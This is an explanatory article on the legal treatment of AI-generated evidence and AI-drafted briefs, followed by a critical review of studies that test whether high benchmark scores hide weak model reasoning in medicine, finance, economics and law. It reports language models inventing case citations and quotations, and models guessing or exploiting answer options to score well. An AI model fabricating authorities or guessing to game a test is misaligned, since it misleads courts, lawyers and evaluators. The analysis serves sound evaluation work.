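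Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last requirement addresses the problem in *Joiner*. Furman (2026) recalls in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the phrase "more likely than not" was added in 2023 because many courts had been letting doubtful experts testify and leaving the jury to decide how much weight they deserved.

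### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies if an expert witness uses AI to reach an opinion. The law is less clear if no expert appears. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented in court by someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The ban on hearsay is unlikely to keep such evidence out, because its purpose is to let the other side cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

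Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft excluded simple scientific instruments. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it for comment in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. By the time comments closed in February 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written submissions.

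Many critics thought the rule unnecessary. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the draft dealt with speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also called it redundant, according to LexVisio (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) liked the rule's aim but predicted that its text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to a similar worry that the rule would make it easier to present AI output without a human expert. "The status quo already allows this," she wrote in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

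Others objected to comparing AI with human experts. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), from a former chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, argues that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. In testimony for the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one witness wanted standards written for machines instead of terms borrowed from human experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers, however, supported the rule because AI outputs often do an expert's job and, without the rule, a party could use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to people.

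The claim of redundancy looks weak when the witness only pressed the button, since Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts. The claim that the problem is rare is harder to judge. Furman reports that some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Errors inside a program are hard to see, so few reported disputes could mean either that the evidence is good or that defendants do not know what to challenge.

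In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The draft now covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and it requires notice to the other side. Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

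The note attached to the draft lists what a judge would consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side has been told enough about how and why it works

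A face-matching system tested on well-lit passport photographs would have trouble with the second item if the police used it on dim footage from a car park.

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. In most cases the court should find that the party offering the output has not shown its method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The drafters thus ask for an explanation first but accept measured performance in its place if an expert can vouch for the measurement. This is close to the FDA's approach to AI evidence in drug applications.

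The revision never went out for comment. On 7 May the committee decided not to advance it until technology experts had examined it in the autumn, when members would also consider whether any rule was needed. The parent body, the Standing Committee, was told of this decision at its meeting on 3 and 4 June but had no proposal to vote on. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule, in any form, was then more than three years from taking effect.

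The autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of whether a recording is genuine. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that OpenAI's policy counsel told the panel she did not believe a scientific method of detecting AI images would exist in the future. The committee's draft rule on deepfakes remained unapproved, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Rule 707 is still a draft. Until something replaces it, judges have to fit AI evidence into the existing rules, and the law firm BLB&G suggests that lawyers using such evidence look to the *Daubert* factors.

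### The lawyer's duty to check

None of these tests applies to a brief, because legal argument is not evidence. The safeguard is instead the lawyer who signs it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal arguments, and that the factual claims have evidence or are likely to have it. If this is untrue, a judge can impose a penalty no more severe than needed to deter a repetition.

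A lawyer who cites an invented case cannot defend doing so by showing that the conclusion is correct. For example, a lawyer might rightly state that a claim has a three-year deadline but cite a case that a language model made up. The judge cannot rely on that citation, and the other side will search for a decision that does not exist. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeal court considered a brief that cited a case invented by ChatGPT. It held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid.

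The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers lawyers' use of AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Under it, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts, for example, may not need to read every contract if they have tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the documents. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority.

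So the legal profession accepts validated outputs for some internal work but wants the reasons themselves checked when a judge will rely on them. This distinction makes sense because a client who receives one poor summary among hundreds may suffer little, and the lawyer can estimate the risk from a sample of the tool's outputs. A judge sees only the brief in front of her, and she can't infer from the tool's average accuracy whether a case cited there supports the point.

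Some courts have added much more to these duties than others. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes judges setting their own guidelines for lawyers who use AI. The Eastern District of Virginia has no standing orders on AI, and the law firm Baker Botts advises lawyers there to verify AI-assisted citations and to expect sanctions for "ghost citations".

### Invented cases and real cases that do not help

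The existence of a cited case is the easier of the two parts of grounding to check. Anyone with a legal database can look up the citation and see whether it leads to the named case, a different case or nothing.

Checking that a case supports the point takes longer than checking that it exists. A real case may concern another statute, or a later court may have overruled it. The quoted passage may come from a dissent, or the judge may have mentioned the point in passing without deciding it. All these citations pass the database search, and a reader may need the whole opinion to find the problem. If a brief cites 24 cases, ruling out invented ones takes 24 minutes at a minute per search, while reading them all takes ten hours at 25 minutes each. AI tools that retrieve real decisions before they write should invent fewer cases, but they can still misread those decisions. A later section gives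 measured error rates.

An invented quotation from a real case falls between the two. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court found in September 2025 that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but had not read the cited cases before filing. The court fined him $10,000. It refused to award the other side its costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not reported the false quotations.

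Federal appeal courts imposed similar penalties in 2026. They do so under their own rules and inherent powers, because Rule 11 governs trial courts.

In February, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief with 21 fabricated quotations or serious misrepresentations of law or fact. She had used AI to write much of the brief and had not checked it. The misrepresentations are harder to catch because confirming that a cited source exists would not expose them. The judges had to compare the brief's claims with the sources.

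In March, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. Their filings contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, and they had refused to explain how they prepared the briefs. The court punished them for the false citations and for their response to the court, and it did not need proof that AI was to blame.

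Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. It had passed 1,000 entries worldwide by spring 2026, up from about 500 the previous November. Many involve people without a lawyer. The database separates fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, but the proportions are a poor guide to how often each occurs. It includes an error only if a judge noticed it and wrote about it, so real cases cited for the wrong point are probably undercounted.

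### One analysis in different hands

Suppose an AI system writes an analysis of a customer's claim against a bank. It correctly concludes that the claim is out of time, but relies on a real case about a different kind of claim. How the law would treat the mistake depends on who uses the analysis.

If a trial judge dismissed a case by adopting an AI system's analysis that relied on the wrong authority, an appeal court could still affirm the dismissal on the right authority. It would not matter how the judge or the system had arrived at the wrong one.

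An agency that adopted the analysis to reject a complaint would be in a weaker position. If the statute barred all late complaints, a court might uphold the rejection because no other result was possible. If the agency had discretion to hear a late complaint, the court would probably send the decision back, because the agency might have heard the complaint if it had understood the law. If emails showed that an official wanted to protect the bank and had asked the system for a respectable reason, the court could set the decision aside because of that motive, even if every citation in the analysis was good.

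Expert evidence would be relevant only to the facts. Judges generally do not let experts testify about what US law means, because that is the judge's job. But the deadline might run from the date the customer could first have noticed the loss, and the bank might use an AI system to estimate that date from thousands of transactions. The bank would then need an expert who could show that the method was reliable and fitted this customer's records. Rule 707 is not in force, so if the bank offered the estimate without an expert, the judge would have to decide what the existing rules require.

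The bank's lawyer has the least room for error. Before putting the analysis in a brief, the lawyer would have to read the case, notice that it concerned a different kind of claim, and find another case that supported the point, even though the judge would have dismissed the claim anyway.

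## How can a high test score hide weak reasoning?

The lawyer in that example can find the mistake by reading the case, but a hospital that reads of a model's 95% score on a medical exam has no similar way to check its reasoning. Researchers have therefore tried to learn about a model's reasoning from its answers alone, by altering a question and seeing whether the answer changes when it should. Scores often fall sharply on the altered questions, which may mean that the model had relied on a shortcut, or that the new questions are harder or odd.

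### What test formats let through

Multiple-choice tests reward elimination and luck as well as knowledge. Suppose a candidate knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest from five options. The expected score is 60% plus a fifth of the remaining 40%, or 68%. If the candidate can also rule out three wrong options on every question they don't know, it rises to 80%. Doctors also rule out possibilities, but they don't start with a short list that is certain to contain the right answer.

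When questions are public, a model may also remember them from its training data. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models each correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical licensing exams. Some of the older questions may have been in the training data, and with so few errors, the exam can hardly show which model would cope best with an unfamiliar patient. Test designers can keep their questions secret or keep replacing them. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical test whose questions can be regenerated. New questions make memorisation less useful, but a model can still find the right answer by eliminating the other options.

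A test that accepts only one answer per question also penalises a model for admitting that information is missing. On a five-option question, a blind guess scores a fifth of a mark on average, while "the scan is missing, so I cannot tell" scores nothing. Training a model to raise its score on such a test would teach it to guess.

### Why a fall in score needs a control

An experiment in *CUE-R* (2026) is an example of a good comparison. GPT-5.2 answered 100 general-knowledge questions using supplied evidence and got 69% right. When the experimenters removed evidence, accuracy fell to 48%. To check whether any change to the evidence would lower accuracy, they also duplicated evidence, which adds text but no information. Accuracy was then 67%, so the missing information probably caused the fall to 48%.

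Most of the experiments on medical, financial and economic questions lack a control of this kind.

### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, this replaced "Reassurance" as the right response to a patient's problem. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025 and were told to reason step by step.

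| Model | Correct on the original, of 68 | Correct after the replacement | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical content is the same. They take the drops in score as a sign of pattern-matching. This fits the earlier hypothesis in the title of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), which found that most of the models it tested failed to choose "none of the above" when it was right.

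But removing the correct answer changes the task slightly. Many medical questions ask for the best of the listed options, and without the best one, the second best may look acceptable. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an unborn animal that has developed its basic form. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without that option, a knowledgeable person might choose "an embryo" because it is so close. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases of this kind from the medical study, although it relied on one person's judgement.

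People also find questions harder when the correct answer is "none of the above". Tam and colleagues cite research in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions, a loss of about a third. In their own experiment on general exam questions, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, a loss of just over a quarter. The comparison is rough because the students and the model answered different questions, but a fall of this size is clearly not limited to machines. Students also guess and eliminate options, so their results don't prove that the models were reasoning.

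Tam and colleagues also ran a control that Bedi and colleagues did not. They replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", and the scores of 28 models stayed near their original level. The phrase alone therefore does little harm, but scores fall when a model has to reject every specific answer. That fall was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer and then see that it is missing from the list.

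Training can change this behaviour without adding much knowledge. After Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such questions, its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct doubled from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. But its accuracy dropped from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase was a wrong option, so the model had partly just learned to choose the phrase more often.

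A better control for the medical study would be to ask the same 68 questions without answer options. If a model answers "reassurance" without options but picks a wrong treatment from the altered list, the error comes from the format rather than a lack of medical knowledge. If it can't produce the answer without seeing it, its original score depended partly on recognizing the correct option. Bedi and colleagues compared only the two multiple-choice versions, so their study can't separate these cases. Its firmest result is that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less accuracy than the other four. Their scores still fell, and with only 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

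### Removing and swapping medical images

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six models on medical questions that pair a short case description with an image, with and without the image. Without it, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, it fell less, from 86.6% to 82.9%.

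A model can score well without the image and still reason soundly if the text describes the patient well enough for a doctor to answer from it. Clinicians who reviewed the tests judged that the *JAMA* questions could mostly be answered this way. So the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image. Without it, GPT-5 still answered 66 of the 175 correctly (37.7%), compared with the 35 or so expected from guessing at random among five options.

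The model was following instructions when it guessed, since the prompt required it to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often refused and scored 3.4%, the lowest in the experiment, even though a hospital would want a model to refuse when a scan is missing.

The researchers also replaced the wrong options one by one with irrelevant ones from other questions. Once all four had been replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the level expected by chance. The original wrong options must therefore have contained clues that helped GPT-5 guess correctly. Question writers often choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which can give it away. GPT-5 could also have found the answer by matching the options to a question in its training data, especially as the text sometimes only asked for the diagnosis.

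Gu and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, but it would be more useful to compare them with the scores of physicians who see the same text and options without the image. If the physicians also scored 38%, the models would be making the sort of informed guess an expert makes, whereas a physician score of 20% would make memorisation or some other quirk of the test more likely.

The wrong options mattered just as much when the image was included. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four wrong options were irrelevant, even though the patient, image and correct answer stayed the same. A multiple-choice score therefore depends partly on how plausible the wrong options are.

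Reordering the answer options hurt accuracy less than the paper's summary suggests. Gu and colleagues write that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". When the image was missing, reordering lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about six points. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, and the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly. Individual answers may still have changed without lowering these overall scores.

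In the last alteration, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as reliance on memorised links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. The paper doesn't report clinicians' scores on both versions, which could have measured the difference in difficulty. The results also count against the simplest form of memorisation, in which a model recognises the question and repeats the old answer every time. Such a model would have scored zero on the swapped version, but GPT-5 got about half of the questions right.

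A model can also become more responsive to a decisive change without becoming safer. *From Mutation to Medication* (November 2026) tests whether models take account of genetic evidence that a tumour will resist a drug. GPT-5 responded to the evidence better than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Yet in 11.9% of cases it gave an unqualified strong recommendation for a drug the tumour would resist, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.8% for GPT-4o.

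### Removing information from finance questions

A question can also leave out information that reasoning cannot supply. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of €2 next year, dividends will grow by 3% a year for ever, and investors require a return of 8%. The standard formula values the share at 2 / (0.08 − 0.03), or €40. If the question omits the required return, the value cannot be determined. At a required return of 10%, for example, it would be about €29. A model that assumes 8% without saying so would still choose €40 from a list, and a test that kept the original answer key would mark it correct.

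In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected English questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams and Chinese questions in the style of the accountancy exams. They then wrote versions that lacked a necessary premise, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, and tested fifteen models. They report "consistent performance drops" when information is missing, but most of the scores in their tables rose.

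| Model | English, complete | English, premise removed | Chinese, complete | Chinese, premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 series | 83.8% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 76.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 89.1% | 10.5% | 84.6% |

When a premise was removed from the questions, 13 of the 15 models scored higher in English, and 10 of 14 did in Chinese. This is because Dai and colleagues marked the incomplete questions against the original answers, which the remaining information no longer justified. As they recognise, a model was marked correct only if its assumption happened to match the answer key. In one example, GPT-5.1-mini got the mark by assuming a particular auditing standard that the question did not mention. A model that pointed out the gap and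 declined to choose would have got no marks. A rise or fall in score therefore doesn't show how well a model notices missing information.

The two versions also differ in more than the missing premise. One original question asks which statement about a bond's return is correct, while its revision asks how far yields will fall and has new options. Another question in the incomplete set asks how a partnership must be taxed for income to pass through to the partners, which a reader can answer from the definition. GPT-OSS-120B's increase from 10.5% to 84.6% in Chinese is too large to result from losing information. The paper's example of a complete Chinese question is about preparing financial reports and its example of an incomplete one is about consumption tax, so the two sets may differ in difficulty.

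A fairer test would remove one premise, keep the rest of the wording and the options the same, and offer "not enough information" in both versions. It would also delete an unnecessary detail from some questions, to check that models don't choose that option whenever a question looks short.

Dai and colleagues came closer to this by replacing the retained answer in the incomplete questions with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 68.2% in English and from 68.5% to 30.6% in Chinese. The GPT-5.2 series, a newer reasoning system, lost only about six points in English and four in Chinese. The test still has the same weakness as the medical replacement study, because rejecting every option is harder than choosing one. Three models, including GPT-OSS-120B, have scores that are identical to two decimal places before and after the change in both languages. This is very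 unlikely to be a coincidence, so those scores are weak evidence that the change didn't affect these models.

### Adding an irrelevant passage to economics problems

The economics experiment is better designed. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each problem also has a second version with an added passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The passage typically adds 37 words to a 226-word problem. Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one.

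The added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 59%. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, which barely changed. The most affected model lost 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage in resisting it. Scores fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for those with no reasoning mode. In the medical replacement study, by contrast, the reasoning models held up better. Sixteen other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, can reason at length but did not do so under the default settings Akimitsu used, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform with that mode on.

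Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because Akimitsu keeps the problems private and anything a model remembered about a problem should help with both versions. The result also doesn't depend on the model judge that graded most of the answers, since the fall was larger, at 21 points, among those that a fixed rule could grade. The title's claim that models become "more confident" has weaker support. It rests partly on the models rating the altered problems as easier by 0.18 on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

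The experiment still has no neutral passage of similar length, such as a sentence about the history of the university that set the exam. Without one, we can't tell whether the models failed to judge what is relevant or whether any extra text would have lowered accuracy as much. Akimitsu also reports no results for graduate students, who may well be distracted too, since people reasonably expect the information in an exam to matter. That expectation is less reasonable at work, where a loan file or a medical record always contains facts that have no bearing on the decision. A bank that gives such files to a model needs to know about the 12-point loss even if the altered problem is unfairly hard.

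### False premises in legal questions

Legal questions from clients often contain mistakes about the law. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) inserted confident false statements into 400 questions on health, finance and law, and measured how often six models corrected them. GPT-5 corrected the false statements in 94% of the basic law questions and 92% of the advanced ones. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B corrected them in 58% and 68%, respectively.

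GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the factual statements behind the legal questions, and a related model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers. Some of the smaller models' failures had little to do with accepting false claims. Qwen3-Next-80B's average across the three fields rose from 73.3% to 94.7% when the researchers excluded questions on which a model had returned a blank or malformed response.

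A model can also fail this test without making a legal error. In one prompt, the user claims that police may demand identification from anyone at any time, and then asks who authorises a search warrant. A model fails if it correctly answers "a judge" but ignores the claim about identification. This may be a fair standard for a lawyer, who should correct a client's dangerous misunderstanding, but it measures helpfulness as well as reasoning.

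When every question in a test opens with a false statement, a model could score 100% by disputing every opening statement, whether or not it was true. To detect this, the test would need a control it lacks, a set of questions that open with true statements in the same confident tone.

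## How sound is the reasoning behind correct medical answers?

Altered exam questions give only indirect evidence about a model's reasoning, since a lower score can have several causes. A more direct method is to have doctors read the model's explanation and grade it separately from the answer. Studies that did this disagree widely. In one, doctors found flaws in the explanations behind about a third of the correct answers. In another, they flagged at most three of 39. According to a widely cited figure, 68% of a model's reasoning was wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the graders counted as a flaw.

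### Correct diagnoses from misread images

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. They gave it 207 questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with an image and five possible answers. The model got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians working from memory and 95.2% for the same physicians when they could look things up.

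The prompt required the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians, each responsible for one specialty, graded every part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with access to the journal's official explanation. Of the 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

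In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it picked the right eye condition but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar one with a very different cause. A doctor looking at the picture could notice the first mistake, but the second is harder to spot because it is an omission from the explanation.

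If a question counted as correct only when the answer and the whole explanation were right, GPT-4V's score would fall from 81.6% to 52.7%. Nobody graded the physicians' explanations, so we can't calculate an equivalent figure for them. They too may have reached some correct answers for poor reasons.

The standard was also strict, as an image description that missed minor details was rated only "partially correct" even if the omissions did not significantly affect the interpretation. Under the guidelines, reasoning was "incorrect" only if it led to a wrong conclusion, so flawed reasoning behind correct answers was presumably rated "partially correct". The 35.5% therefore includes both trivial and serious errors.

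Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. To see whether another would agree, Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade the 34 internal medicine cases, and they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two graders who each marked a random 80% of explanations correct would agree 68% of the time. If they agreed 84% of the time, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The physicians' kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and lowest, at 0.47, for the image descriptions, where they found the most flaws.

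Less skilled graders may also have missed some flaws in the model's explanations. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws, though this compares only nine physicians, one per specialty.

### Where the 68% figure comes from

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how scientists use reasoning models, cites a medical model that reached 95% accuracy although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. The figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, but that study supports a much weaker conclusion.

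Maharana and colleagues collected 160 patient records at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which was a reasoning model in the sense used here. Each model diagnosed 60 patients in four set-ups, some of which gave it access to earlier cases or had it review its own first response. The best combination of model and set-up scored 95%, while several others scored between 70% and 78%. Since 85% of the patients in the dataset had rheumatoid arthritis, a program that always gave that diagnosis would have been right about 85% of the time.

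The specialists graded explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They graded an explanation "correct" if it matched their own reasoning, "minor flaw" if it was partly accurate but contained several errors, and "major flaw" if it was entirely unsound despite the right diagnosis.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash: diagnosis right | Gemini 2.0 Flash: explanation correct | GPT-4o: diagnosis right | GPT-4o: explanation correct |
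|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| With earlier cases | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Two rounds | 90% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Three rounds | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

Every percentage in the table is based on ten patients, so one patient changes it by ten percentage points. Maharana and colleagues do not show how they calculated the 68%, and they describe it variously as a share of the reasoning, of the "reasoning tokens" and of the explanations. On average, 30% of the explanations in the table are correct and 70% have some flaw, so the 68% probably includes minor flaws. If minor flaws are acceptable, Gemini's average gap between accuracy and reasoning shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 33.

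The explanations the specialists read were also produced separately from the diagnoses. The diagnostic prompt told the models to output only the diagnosis. A separate prompt then supplied a diagnosis and asked for reasons for and against it, with a list of 12 clinical factors to consider. The grades therefore measure how well a model can justify a diagnosis it has been given, rather than the reasoning that led to it. A later section discusses whether such explanations reflect what produced the answer.

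Some of these justifications were still bad. One 45-year-old woman's record listed joint pain and swelling as her main problem but had "no" entered for both further down. Gemini cited the swelling as evidence for rheumatoid arthritis and its absence as evidence against it, without addressing the conflict. It treated pain that grew worse with activity and eased with rest as evidence for the disease, although the prompt described the opposite pattern as typical. It also mentioned a previous diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis that was not in her history, perhaps because the prompt had supplied the diagnosis. The specialists rated this a major flaw.

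*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, describes a larger test by the same team with newer models. A consultant rheumatologist and two fellows graded six models' explanations for 50 new patients on a four-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 36 correct justifications and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave 28, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten and QwQ, another reasoning model, gave six. The best diagnostic accuracy was 82%, in a dataset where 84% of patients had the disease.

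Flawed justifications were also common in the larger test, but estimates of how common vary widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave correct explanations in at most 40% of cases in the first study and 72% in the second. The abstract by Verma and colleagues does not report how well the three graders agreed or how many of the flawed justifications accompanied correct diagnoses, so it gives no rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

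### Studies that found mostly sound reasoning

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) assessed the full DeepSeek-R1 much more favourably. The model answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly, and the researchers, one of them a practising clinician, judged the reasoning behind its correct answers sound. In one question, a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has a bladder infection. The model rejected ampicillin because bacteria are often resistant to it, ceftriaxone because it is too broad for a simple infection, and doxycycline because it is unsafe in pregnancy. It chose nitrofurantoin, which is effective and safe at that stage.

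This is a good explanation, but the study has no figure comparable to the 35.5% for GPT-4V. Moëll and colleagues concentrated on the seven wrong answers and described only a few of the correct ones in detail. They did not grade each correct explanation on a scale or measure agreement between graders. They noted small weaknesses in the correct examples, such as a digression about another antibiotic, and a strict grader might have marked some of these explanations "partially correct".

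Even the wrong answers contained a good deal of sound reasoning. For a patient whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply, the model recognised the emergency and the probable cause, a clot from the heart, but chose surgery without the blood thinner that should come first. In another case it worked out the right answer and then gave the letter of a different one. A test that checks only answers would give this slip the same score as complete ignorance of the subject.

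Wrong answers also came with longer reasoning, averaging 8,118 characters compared with 3,648 for correct ones. Moëll and colleagues propose that a reader could treat length as a warning sign, with 5,000 characters as a practical threshold. But they chose the threshold from the same 100 questions, only seven of which had wrong answers, and harder questions may need longer reasoning anyway, so the idea needs to be tested on new questions.

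Expert graders also make mistakes. In a question about enzymes, the model wrongly concluded that hexokinase works at a high maximum rate. Moëll and colleagues identify this error in one passage but repeat it in their summary of the case, which describes hexokinase as "high-capacity".

In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days of discharge, using either structured records (tables of test results and vital signs) or written discharge summaries. Five clinicians used a more explicit scale, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), to rate explanations from the best-performing model for each task.

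| Prediction and source | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Death, structured records | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, structured records | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

The clinicians also marked specific errors on a checklist, which gives the most direct evidence on right answers with wrong reasons. Of the 100 predictions they reviewed, 39 were correct, and among those they flagged one case of flawed logic and two of inappropriate confidence. These flags may overlap, so two or three of the 39 explanations (5% to 8%) had a listed flaw. None of the 39 contained a factual error, whereas 17 of the 60 false alarms did. With so few correct predictions, the true rate of flaws could be as high as one in five.

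The explanations scored well even though 61 of the 100 predictions were wrong. Nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, in which the model predicted a death or readmission that never occurred. These results are compatible because an explanation can weigh a seriously ill patient's risks sensibly even if the predicted event does not happen. But a high rating for reasoning therefore gives little assurance that the prediction is right.

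The clinicians also saw the true outcome while they rated. This may have made them more forgiving of explanations for correct predictions and more likely to look for errors in explanations for wrong ones. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. Zhu and colleagues say that each clinician rated a random 20 of the 100 cases, so it is unclear how many cases were rated by several clinicians.

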